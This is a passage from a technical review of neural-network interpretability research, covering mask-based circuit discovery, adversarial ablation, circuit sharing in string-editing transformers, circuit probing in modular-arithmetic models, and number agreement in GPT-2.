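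Wei and colleagues ran their own random-network control on two speech encoders, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. These are their test accuracies for recognizing which of 15 vowels a speaker pronounced:

| | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pretrained encoder with a trained output layer | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| Circuit from the pretrained encoder | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| Circuit from a random encoder | 77.3% | 74.3% |

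They argue that a search that merely built circuits out of noise would do as well in a random network as in a pretrained one, but the search does worse in random networks. This gap shows that pretrained weights are better material for circuits, not that the pretrained network was already using the circuit. In Wav2Vec 2.0, the circuit made from random weights beat the full pretrained encoder by 19 points, and the circuit from pretrained weights beat it by 30, so the pretrained circuit was doing something that the full encoder was not. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest that training the mask may adapt the network much as fine-tuning does.

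### Adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise the more general objection that an ordinary mask search only checks what happens when all the discarded weights are off together. Suppose component A adds 5 to an output and component B subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so the search can discard both. Switching off only one changes the output by 5, which shows that the network uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that a part is unused only if one can remove it, wholly or partly and in any combination with other unused parts, without changing the output. They consider it very unlikely that the masks in earlier work would pass this test.

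Their alternative, adversarial parameter decomposition, doesn't start from single weights or from named subroutines. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly one pattern, v, is present in the incoming values and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the output. A correction term makes up any difference from the original matrix. For every position in a text, a second network estimates each piece's causal importance g, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for essential. The program then runs the model with each piece at strength

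m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. An essential piece always stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one can take any strength at all. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original model's, both for random values of r and for values that an optimizer has picked to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces small and discourage pieces that combine unrelated jobs.

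The requirement about combinations is meant to exclude invented mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with one component for each training example, designed to produce the right output for that example when all the other components are off. This decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and pass an ordinary ablation test, but have nothing to do with how the model works. It should fail the stricter requirement, because switching on components made for other examples would interfere with the output.

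They tried the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. The researchers looked for the pieces responsible, first with an ordinary mask and then with adversarial ablation:

| | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", other pieces off | Probability of "her" under adversarial ablation |
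|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Search with adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two sensible pathways, one that carries the information that a princess is female and one that responds to the verb. They correspond almost exactly to the most influential pieces in the larger set, so the ordinary mask did not create them. But it left out most of what the model was doing, including suppressing other predictions. So besides finding a module or creating one, a mask may pick out real parts of a mechanism and make them look like the whole.

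It is unclear how far this applies to the odd-one-out experiments. The six pieces only had to get one word right in one sentence, whereas an "inside" mask has to work on thousands of sets of pictures. Shortcuts are therefore less likely, though still possible, since masks on random networks also work across whole datasets. Adversarial ablation also tests whether a subnetwork contains everything the network uses for "inside". Lepori and colleagues need only the weaker claim that removing the subnetwork harms "inside" much more than "contact", which could hold even if the mask is incomplete.

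The stricter standard can count inactive circuits as used. Suppose that a model contains 100 inactive circuits, half of which add 0.1 to an output while the other half subtract 0.1, so that their effects cancel. An optimizer that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 5, even though no single circuit matters. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such circuits as used, so they make the optimizer apply the same values of r to a whole batch of texts, which stops it from exploiting coincidences in a single text. They haven't settled how much robustness to demand, but they suggest considering which ablations a researcher might realistically perform.

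Their own decomposition is only partly robust. The KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160. Keeping just the pieces with nonzero importance made the model predict text only about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. Nobody names the subroutines beforehand, so someone has to work out afterwards which pieces belong together and what they do.

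## String-editing circuits that can be shared and combined

Lepori and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, so they could not test whether one network uses the same part in several tasks. Mondorf and colleagues studied this in *Circuit Compositions* (posted October 2024, revised June 2025). They trained one network on ten string-editing operations and searched for the subnetwork, or circuit, behind each. They then tested each circuit on the other operations, measured how much the circuits overlapped, and combined some of them in pairs.

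### Ten operations on strings

The operations come from PCFG SET, an artificial translation task that Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Compositionality decomposed*. The network reads a command with one or two strings of symbols and writes the edited string:

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
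| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B , C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B , C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B , C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B , C D | A B |

Commands can nest. "Echo remove_first D K , E F" discards D K and doubles the last remaining symbol, which gives E F F. "Append swap F G H , repeat I J" turns the first string into H G F and the second into I J I J, then joins them. Hupkes and colleagues never used the same string argument twice, so memorizing whole answers would do little to help a network.

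Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters. Its six encoder layers process the command, and its six decoder layers write the answer one symbol at a time, using cross-attention to look up information in the encoder. The roughly 83,000 training examples covered all ten operations and their combinations. The network got between 94 and 100 percent right on the six single-string operations, but only 85 percent on append and 83 percent on prepend.

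For each operation, the researchers generated 16,000 examples to train a mask and 4,000 to test it. Each set contains only one operation, although a command may apply it several times in a row.

### Masking activations and scoring the result

Like Lepori and colleagues' search, this one uses continuous sparsification, but it masks activations instead of weights. In the main experiments, it replaces the removed activations with their averages for the operation being studied.

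To compare circuits across operations, Mondorf and colleagues needed a score with fixed limits, which the KL divergence lacks. If p is the full network's distribution over the next symbol, q is the circuit's and r is the average of the two, faithfulness is

F = 1 − [KL(p‖r) + KL(q‖r)] / (2 log 2).

The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no symbol in common. Suppose the full network gives D a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.91. A circuit that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 picks the wrong symbol but still scores 0.47. A circuit can therefore get a middling score even if it always picks a different symbol from the full network. Accuracy is stricter because it counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is correct.

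The researchers first checked the method on networks whose circuits they knew. They wrote copy, echo, reverse and swap as short programs and compiled each one into the weights of a small transformer with a tool called Tracr. The search recovered every neuron that the programs used. For copy, it kept 4 of the attention module's 15 outputs and nothing from the feed-forward module. This shows that the search can separate working units from idle ones, but these networks are an easy test. Each has one to six layers, handles strings of four symbols and contains a single program. The trained network has ten operations in the same activations and may have several ways to compute the same answer.

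### Circuits that can copy

In the trained network, the single-string circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.94 to 0.96 on their own operations, and the two-string circuits scored 0.90 to 0.99. Several circuits could also copy:

| Circuit | Activations kept | Accuracy on own operation | Accuracy on copy | Share of the copy circuit it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 13% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
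| echo | 15% | 93% | 83% | 56% |
| repeat | 20% | 86% | 90% | 42% |
| swap | 16% | 94% | 65% | 54% |
| shift | 16% | 95% | 16% | 55% |
| reverse | 16% | 96% | 0% | 57% |

The repeat circuit copies slightly better than it repeats. After the last symbol of the string, it has to stop if the command is "copy" and start the string again if the command is "repeat". Its faithfulness on copy at that position is 1.00, so it must still be responding to the command word.

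The copy circuit, however, can't do the other circuits' tasks. It gets no echo or repeat examples right, even though copying a string twice would repeat it. On swap, its faithfulness is 0.64 over all positions but 0.01 at positions where swapping and copying give different symbols, so it keeps copying when the command is "swap". It still gets 16 percent of the swap examples right, probably because two swaps in a row restore the original string.

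Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others and suggest that echo, repeat and swap may use it. The last column of the table gives limited support for this. Each of the other circuits contains about half of the copy circuit, but those that contain more of it are not better at copying. The reverse circuit contains the most and cannot copy at all, and the best at copying is the repeat circuit, which contains the least.

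The overlap is nevertheless well above chance. The copy and echo circuits have an IoU of 0.39, compared with about 0.08 for two random masks of the same sizes, or about 0.13 if the masks also match the circuits' number of activations in each module. The network uses many of the same activations for different operations, but these may do work that every operation needs, such as encoding the position of each symbol, rather than the copying itself.

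The prepend circuit is the most versatile of the two-string circuits, with 88 percent accuracy on remove_second, 64 percent on append and 41 percent on remove_first. To prepend, a network has to find the comma and read both strings, so this circuit plausibly includes what the other three operations need. It is also the largest of the ten circuits, with 39 percent of the activations. A larger circuit is closer to the full network, which can perform every operation, so size may explain part of its versatility.

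### What changes under zero ablation

When Mondorf and colleagues trained the masks with zeros in place of averages, the echo, repeat and swap circuits all fell to about 1 percent accuracy on copy. The repeat and swap circuits also did poorly on their own operations, with 23 and 25 percent accuracy. But the echo circuit was still 76 percent accurate on echo, so general damage does not explain its failure to copy.

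Much of the trouble seems to be in ending the answer at the right position. On copy, the zero-ablated echo and repeat circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.68 and 0.74 over all positions, but only 0.13 and 0.08 at the position where the answer should end. One extra symbol makes the whole answer wrong, so these circuits may still do most of the copying. The swap circuit does not fit this pattern. Its faithfulness on copy is 0.65 at the start and end of the string, the only positions where swapping and copying give different symbols, and 0.63 over all positions.

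In the main experiments, which used mean ablation, the echo circuit copied with 83 percent accuracy while everything outside it was fixed at its average value. Those constants may supply signals that copying needs. For the two-string operations, the kind of ablation made little difference.

The copy circuits found with mean ablation and with zero ablation have an IoU of only 0.19, about half that of the copy and echo circuits under mean ablation. Circuits for the same operation can therefore overlap less than circuits for different operations.

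In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in GPT-2. They masked connections between modules to find circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they penalized a second search for using the same connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 of 2,351 connections (an IoU of 0.041). Mondorf and colleagues found identical masks when they repeated the prepend search with five random seeds. This shows that their search is stable, but not that the network contains only one prepend circuit.

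### Uniting two circuits

To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every activation that either mask kept. The remaining activations took their average values from the first circuit's operation, so the order of the pair matters. The researchers report five unions, with these accuracies in percent:

| Union | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
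| repeat, then reverse | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| swap, then reverse | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |
| swap, then repeat | 89 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 84 | 31 |
| shift, then echo | 94 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
| reverse, then echo | 54 | 6 | 0 | 80 | 27 | 15 |

The most striking gain is on echo, where the repeat circuit alone gets 6 percent of examples right and the reverse circuit none, but their union gets 78 percent. On shift, the swap and reverse circuits each get at most 7 percent alone and 33 percent when combined. On reverse, the swap and repeat circuits each get at most 27 percent alone and 56 percent when combined.

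The losses from combining circuits are just as large. The union of repeat and reverse contains the entire reverse circuit, yet accuracy on reverse drops from 96 to 10 percent. Adding the repeat circuit to the swap circuit produces a network that cannot repeat at all. In all five unions, the first circuit's operation is preserved better than the second's, which suggests that running with the first circuit's average values impairs the second circuit. Combining each pair in the opposite order would test this.

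Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse circuit moves the repeat circuit's activity towards a state from which the network can perform another operation it knows, here echo. This is a weaker claim than saying that echo is built from repeat and reverse, and it fits the sizes of the circuits. The union keeps about 28 percent of the activations. Half of the echo circuit lies in the repeat circuit and 46 percent in the reverse circuit, so the union contains between half and nearly all of it. Since the network learned echo in training, and its command contains the word "echo", the union may simply restore enough of an existing mechanism. A useful control would be to add the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit and check whether echo improves as much.

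In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) combined circuits that each detect one vowel or consonant in the speech encoder HuBERT. Here too, a plain union did much worse than running the circuits separately, partly because dense circuits dominated sparse ones. To correct for this, the method scales circuits towards the geometric mean of their densities. If two circuits keep 2 and 18 percent of a weight matrix, the mean is 6 percent, so the method multiplies the first by 3 and the second by ⅓. The circuits also interfered with each other, because a weight that one circuit depends on can harm another. To limit this, the method goes through the matrices one at a time and shares a matrix only if every circuit still performs almost as well as before.

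With 39 circuits merged in this way, the system identified 64.8 percent of syllables, compared with 66.0 percent for separate circuits. This is good evidence that circuits can be made to share weights with little loss of accuracy. The merging procedure creates the sharing, however, so the result is only weak evidence that HuBERT shares weights between circuits in normal use. The step that combines a consonant and a vowel into a syllable also takes place outside the network.

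None of the five string-editing unions had to carry out two different operations in one command, such as "swap repeat A B C". The circuits for swap and repeat might not be enough for this, even if they worked together perfectly. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers that predict the next step of a formal proof. The circuits for proofs that combine rules included components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. In a network with few nonzero weights, removing these extra components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on proofs that needed one rule.

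### Why the earlier study found so little sharing

Csordás and colleagues found that a network had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Mondorf and colleagues, whose results look like the opposite, masked activations instead of weights. An activation mask treats a unit as shared even if two functions use it through different weights. In the sum-and-difference network from the first section, the colour and shape weights have an IoU of 0, but activation masks on the hidden layer would have an IoU of 1 because both functions need both hidden units.

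The same thing happens in a trained language model. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) masked GPT-2's weights and connections together. Across six pairs of grammar tasks, the circuits shared 15 to 21 percent of their connections but only 1 to 6 percent of their weights. Each kind of mask kept about 3 percent of its entries on average, so chance would give an overlap of about 1.5 percent for both. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the tasks have little in common.

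Csordás and colleagues also gave the two sums separate input and output units, whereas all ten string operations use the same symbols, input positions and output layer. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position, so some reuse is built in. Sharing is much easier to learn under these conditions, and some sharing would be hard to avoid.

Comparing similar operations also tests something different from comparing identical ones. Echo and copy can share the machinery for reading and writing symbols but differ in what they do at the end, whereas the two sums were the same function throughout. A network could share general machinery across related operations and still learn an identical function twice when that function's inputs arrive in different places.

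The most important difference is that Csordás and colleagues removed subnetworks, whereas Mondorf and colleagues kept circuits and ablated the rest. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may omit parts of the network that an operation uses. Their results show that the echo circuit can copy, but not that the network depends on the same activations for copy and echo. If removing the activations shared by the copy and echo circuits ruined both operations but not shift, the case for a shared copying mechanism would be much stronger.

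Even that would not show that sharing helps with new combinations, because this network was trained on the operations in combination. On this task, Hupkes and colleagues' transformer scored 92 percent on an ordinary test set, but 72 percent when the test paired words that had never occurred together in training. Searching for circuits in networks trained without such pairs could show whether the networks whose circuits share more parts also handle the missing pairs better.

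## Circuit probing in small arithmetic transformers

The masks in the earlier experiments were trained on the network's final output. This suits an operation such as copying, whose result appears in the output, but a network may also need intermediate variables, which are quantities that never appear there. To compute a² + b, for example, it may first compute a². In *Uncovering Causal Variables in Transformers Using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained masks on the output of a single block inside a network to find the neurons that compute such a variable. They tested the method on one-layer transformers that do modular arithmetic, in which each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number.

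### From a hypothesis to a circuit

Circuit probing starts with a guess about which variable the network computes. The experimenter labels every input with that variable's value. If the variable is a² modulo 113, then a = 2 and a = 111 get the same label, because 2² = 4 and 111² = 12,321, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 113. A part of the network that computes this variable should respond similarly to these two inputs and differently to inputs with other labels.

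The experimenter then picks a block, either an attention module or a feed-forward module (MLP). Each block adds a vector to the transformer's residual stream. The search uses the vector that the chosen block adds at the last position in the sequence, where the network gives its answer. Lepori and colleagues run a separate search for each block.

Since a block rarely has only one function, the researchers next train a mask over its neurons. They use continuous sparsification with a size penalty, as in their odd-one-out experiments, but all the weights of a neuron share one mask entry, so a mask for one of these small blocks has only a few hundred entries, compared with about 20 million for ResNet50.

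The loss that trains the mask comes from work on how networks separate classes. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, define it as follows for n examples with vectors x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j ≠ i, yⱼ = yᵢ} exp(−d(xᵢ, xⱼ)/T) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(−d(xᵢ, xₖ)/T) ]

Here d is the distance between two vectors. If we pick a random neighbour for each example, with closer neighbours more likely, the fraction in square brackets is the probability that the neighbour has the same label. The loss is low when this probability is high. Suppose an example has one neighbour with the same label at distance 0.1 and two with other labels at distances 1.0 and 1.2. The probability is 0.57 when the temperature T is 1, and above 0.999 when T is 0.1, because distant neighbours then hardly count. Frosst and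 colleagues use squared straight-line distance. Lepori and colleagues use cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

To test the resulting circuit, the researchers store the vector from one randomly chosen example of each label, then give every new example the label of the nearest stored vector. The test is demanding because a single example represents each class.

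It also has an unusual baseline for squares, 50 percent rather than the 1 or 2 percent expected from blind guessing. Suppose a block passes on which number a is without squaring it. The vectors for 2 and 111 are then unrelated, and the classifier has stored only one of them. It will be right for zero and for one number in each of the 56 such pairs, which makes 57 of the 113 numbers.

The last step is to ablate the circuit by inverting the mask within the block, and to measure how well the network still does its task.

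### Other ways to look for a variable

Researchers usually look for a variable in a network with a probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict the variable from the network's internal values. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of those values. A nonlinear probe, which in these experiments has a hidden layer of 256 units, can do more of the computation itself. Either kind can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

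Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a probe can predict a variable well from a network's internal values even when the network makes little use of it. Amnesic probing erases the variable from those values and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. To erase it, they train a linear classifier to predict the variable, remove the directions the classifier relies on, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

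In the last layer of BERT, a linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always giving the most common answer. Yet erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at 94 percent. Erasing information about detailed parts of speech lowered it to 12 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56 percent. BERT's word predictions therefore depend on parts of speech at that layer but not on where phrases begin, although a probe can read both.

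Causal abstraction makes a more specific prediction than erasure. It tests whether some part of the network plays the same role as a variable in a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that computes x + y + z, perhaps by adding x and y first. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the values at the suspected location of x + y with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

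The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers must find which values to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) automated this search with Boundless DAS, which learns a rotation of a layer's values and how many of the rotated dimensions to swap. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

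The drawback is that the experimenter must specify the whole algorithm to predict what the network should answer after a swap. No one can write down that algorithm for predicting the next word in ordinary text. Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing to test one variable without a theory of the rest of the algorithm.

### Two ways to compute a difference of squares

The first arithmetic task was a² − b² modulo 113. A network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could use the identity a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and multiply the sum by the difference. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so we cannot tell from the network's outputs which one it uses.

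The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It has four attention heads and represents each position with 128 numbers. They looked for all four candidate variables at the last position, after the attention block. The table gives decoding accuracy for circuit probing and the two ordinary probes, and interchange intervention accuracy for Boundless DAS:

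| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Boundless DAS | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The network evidently squares the two numbers and subtracts. Circuit probing's 99 percent scores are well above the 50 percent a block could reach by passing on a and b unchanged. All the methods gave less evidence of the squares in the feed-forward block's own output, so the attention block seems to compute them.

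Ablating the a² circuit lowered test accuracy from 100 to 0.8 percent, and ablating the −b² circuit lowered it to 0.9 percent, both chance level for 113 possible answers. The circuits for a + b and a − b contained no neurons. No choice of neurons made the block's output sort inputs by those variables, so keeping any neuron only added to the size penalty. Ablating these empty circuits left accuracy at 100 percent.

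The drop to chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the two circuits contains about 53 percent of the block's parameters, and removing that much of an attention block might ruin almost any calculation. The circuits must also overlap. The penalty did little to keep them small, since at λ = 10⁻⁶ keeping all of the block's roughly 65,000 weights would add less than 0.07 to the loss. Without a control that removes as many randomly chosen neurons, the main evidence for squaring is the contrast between the 99 and 1 percent scores.

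Lepori and colleagues also found support for the same answer by training the finished network further on a² alone or on a + b alone. The network learned a² faster than an untrained network did, and a + b more slowly. This experiment used no mask or probe, so problems with those methods cannot explain the result.

They also ran an amnesic test with LEACE, a newer erasure method. Erasing a² or −b² after the attention block left 1.8 percent accuracy, while erasing a + b or a − b left about 35 percent. The drop to 35 percent is surprising because linear probes had found no trace of either variable. A likely explanation is that linear erasure of a variable with n values can remove up to n − 1 dimensions. Since a + b has 113 values, erasing it can remove up to 112 of the 128 dimensions, including any that carry other information. A square modulo 113 has only 57 possible values, so erasing a² can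 remove at most 56 dimensions, yet it reduced accuracy more. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the squares than the accuracies alone would indicate.

Only the counterfactual embedding method failed. A counterfactual embedding is an internal vector that the experimenter adjusts until a probe outputs a different value of the variable, such as 25 instead of 9. If the probe decodes information that the network uses, the network's answer should change to match. The adjustments always changed the linear probes' output as intended, but the network gave the matching answer in only about 1 percent of cases. Since every other method indicated that the network uses a² and −b², the researchers concluded that the adjusted vectors exploit quirks of the probe and destroy information the network needs.

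They also tested whether circuit probing works because of its loss rather than its mask. They trained a linear probe with the same loss and evaluated it using one stored example per label. The probe did poorly in all three arithmetic experiments.

### A variable that two tasks share

In the second experiment, one transformer learned two tasks. Each input contains a marker for the task and three numbers, a, b and c. Both tasks depend on the remainder of a after division by 29, which the researchers call the shared variable. Task 1 also depends on the remainder of b, its free variable, and Task 2 also depends on the remainder of c, its free variable.

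Circuit probing and linear probes found the two relevant variables for each task in the attention block and no evidence of the irrelevant one. Boundless DAS also found the relevant variables, with accuracies of 93 or 94 percent. The nonlinear probe decoded all three numbers well, including the one the task ignores. Attention probably passes on some information about every input number, and a probe with its own hidden layer can decode information that the rest of the network does not use.

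Lepori and colleagues then asked whether the network computes the shared variable once for both tasks and the free variables in separate neurons. They removed each circuit and tested the network on both tasks:

| Circuit removed | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared variable, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Free variable of Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
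| Free variable of Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The first two rows suggest that both tasks use the same mechanism to reduce *a*. If the network had learned a separate mechanism for each task, removing the one found on Task 1 should have left Task 2 largely intact. The lower rows form a double dissociation, because each removal hurts the task that needs the variable far more than the task that doesn't.

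But the ablation also badly damages the task that should have survived. Removing the circuit for a variable that this task never uses leaves the network with fewer than half of its answers right in one case and fewer than a third in the other. So either the circuits for the free variables include neurons that do other work, or setting them to zero disturbs the rest of the calculation. This also weakens the evidence for reuse, because some of the damage in the first two rows may be general damage rather than the loss of a shared computation.

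The ablations also cover only part of each circuit. An attention block has one matrix that computes queries, keys and values, and another that writes the result back to the residual stream. The two free-variable circuits were mostly distinct in the first matrix but overlapped almost completely in the second, so the researchers removed neurons only from the first. This choice is easier to defend than picking masks by the size of the ablation effect, as in the odd-one-out experiments, because it was based on mask overlap rather than accuracy. However, the table therefore describes separation in only one matrix. Removing the whole of either circuit would have removed nearly everything the other needs in the second matrix.

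The positions of the numbers in the input may explain much of the pattern. In the first matrix, attention head 1 mostly handles the free variable of Task 1 and head 2 that of Task 2, although both circuits extend to other heads. Since b and c occupy different positions, using different heads is a natural way for the network to retrieve one or the other. The number a is in the same position in both tasks, so a shared computation is easy to learn. Csordás and colleagues' network, by contrast, learned addition twice when the two pairs of numbers had separate input units. A harder test of reuse would put the shared number in a different position for each task.

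The other methods did not reveal this organisation. Counterfactual embeddings made from the nonlinear probes lowered accuracy to about 2 percent for every variable, including the irrelevant one. Lepori and colleagues argue that causal abstraction cannot address the question either, because it measures particular changes in behaviour rather than how the network arranges its computations. This claim seems too strong, because an experimenter could find the dimensions that carry a on Task 1, swap the same dimensions on Task 2, and see whether the answers change as predicted. If they did, that would be good evidence that both tasks use the same representation of a.

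### A circuit that forms before the network generalizes

The third task was a² + b modulo 113, and this time the researchers trained the network on only a third of the possible pairs. Under these conditions a network can show delayed generalization, often called grokking, in which it learns the training answers early but does badly on new pairs until much later. Test accuracy rose slowly for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed quickly and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

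Other researchers had already suggested that in such cases the network builds a general method gradually, well before test accuracy jumps, but they had to work out the network's entire algorithm to show this. Lepori and colleagues only had to guess that the network would compute a². They ran circuit probing on networks saved at different stages of training and found that accuracy for a² rose steadily and passed 90 percent before epoch 10,000. The attention block could therefore square a by the time test accuracy began to climb rapidly. The delay may come from the remaining steps, since the network also has to add b, produce the right output and stop relying on memorized answers.

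A linear probe, by contrast, has near-perfect accuracy for a² almost from the start of training. It also scores 100 percent for b² in the finished network, although the task does not require squaring b. Circuit probing scores 54.9 percent on b², close to the 50 percent that a block can reach by passing on b unchanged.

The linear probe can succeed because it can do the squaring itself. The network has to bring b to the last position to add it. Suppose it represents each of the 113 possible numbers by its own vector of 128 values, with no vector a weighted sum of the others. A linear classifier can then assign any label to any number, as a lookup table can, so it can learn b² even if the network never computes it. In the real network, the same vector also carries information about a, which makes probing harder but evidently not impossible. The mask in circuit probing can only keep or drop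 neurons, so it succeeds only if the neurons it keeps already give similar vectors for numbers with the same square modulo 113, such as b = 2 and b = 111.

This also explains why linear probes did well in the other two experiments. In the first, a + b depends on two numbers, so a table for single numbers does not help the probe. In the second, the task did not require the network to carry the irrelevant number to the last position in a form a linear probe could read. Linear probes are most misleading when the network needs a number but not the function of it that the experimenter is testing for.

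The early stages of training also provide a check on the mask search. Cao and colleagues, whose subnetwork probing was a forerunner of this method, hold that a good probe should score high on a trained network and low on one with reset weights. Circuit probing could not find the a² circuit at the start of training, even though the search was no more constrained then than later. The low score for b² in the trained network is further evidence that, with a few hundred neurons to choose from and a demanding test, the search did not create the variables it was meant to detect.

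### Why ablating the wrong circuit also does damage

The classifier had already shown that the circuit the search returned for b² does not compute b². Removing this circuit still made the network's performance collapse, just as removing the circuit for a² did. Lepori and colleagues say that this effect was hard to predict, given the classifier's result. Someone who looked only at the ablations would conclude that the network uses b².

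The loss may explain the collapse. Frosst and colleagues point out that it can be low even when a class forms several separate clusters, provided that each contains only that class. A block that passes on b unchanged produces this arrangement for b², with one cluster for b = 2 and another for b = 111.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Take a batch of 500 examples, the size the researchers used in the first experiment, and set T to 1. Suppose that the vectors for different values are at right angles. The average loss is then roughly as follows:

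| What the masked block's output represents | Chance of picking a neighbour with the same b² | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about b | 1.8% | 4.03 |
| b itself | 3.2% | 3.43 |
| b² | 4.7% | 3.06 |

Isolating b reduces the loss about 60 percent as much as computing b² would. The size penalty is less than 0.07, far too small to cancel this reduction, so the search can return the neurons that carry b. The network never squares b, but it needs b to compute a² + b, so removing these neurons ruins its answers.

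The nearest-neighbour test exposes the mistake because it stores only one vector for each value of b² and so misses the other cluster. Damage from ablation is evidence that the network uses a variable only if the circuit computes that variable. A high decoding score without ablation is not enough either, as the phrase boundaries in BERT show. Circuit probing passes both tests for a² but only the ablation test for b², so the network depends on the neurons found for b² for something else.

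Boundless DAS did not produce this error. In a separate analysis of the same training run, swapping a² produced the predicted answers more often as training went on, while swapping b² never did.

### Neurons with several jobs, and variables that cannot be swapped

Circuit probing keeps or drops whole neurons, so it has difficulty when a neuron contributes to more than one variable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated features, which blurs the boundaries of circuits. If one neuron carried a² + b² and another a² − b², as in the sum-and-difference network from the first section, no choice of neurons would isolate a², but Boundless DAS could find it by rotating the two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly criticize earlier mask searches, including Csordás and colleagues', because a network's computations may not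 line up with its neurons or single weights.

The most important limit, according to Lepori and colleagues, is that circuit probing cannot replace one value of a variable with another. Each block adds a single vector to the residual stream, and they do not know how the circuits in the block combine to produce it. They can remove the a² circuit, but they cannot make the network treat a = 3 as a = 5 and check that its answer changes from 9 + b to 25 + b. That change would be stronger evidence than a failure after ablation, because many kinds of damage can make a network fail but very few would shift every answer by exactly 16.

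The researchers also caution that in systems people use, the method can provide evidence that a network performs a computation but cannot yet show that it does not. In the first experiment, the empty circuits for a + b and a − b were convincing because the network had one layer, the researchers could list the plausible algorithms, and several other methods agreed. In a large language model, an empty or useless circuit could also mean that the computation is spread over several blocks, or that its neurons serve too many other purposes for a mask to separate them.

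## Intermediate variables in pretrained language models

Circuit probing tests a single variable, so researchers can also apply it to pretrained language models. To continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a model needs the grammatical number of the subject, "keys", whatever else affects its prediction. Lepori and colleagues used circuit probing to look for this variable in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers).

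### Number agreement in GPT-2

The researchers used Marvin and Linzen's templates to generate sentence openings that stop just before the word that has to agree. In the subject-verb task, "the farmers that the taxi driver admires" calls for "are". In the reflexive-pronoun task, "the consultants that the parents loved doubted" calls for "themselves". Each opening contains a distractor, a noun such as "driver" that the next word should not agree with. The researchers used the masks to look for neurons whose output at the last word separates openings that need a singular form from those that need a plural one.

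After removing a circuit, the researchers compared the model's scores for "is" and "are" and counted the model as correct if the form that matched the subject scored higher. For pronouns, they compared "themselves" with "himself" and then with "herself". They also tested openings with two distractors, such as "the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate", although they had trained the masks only on openings with one distractor.

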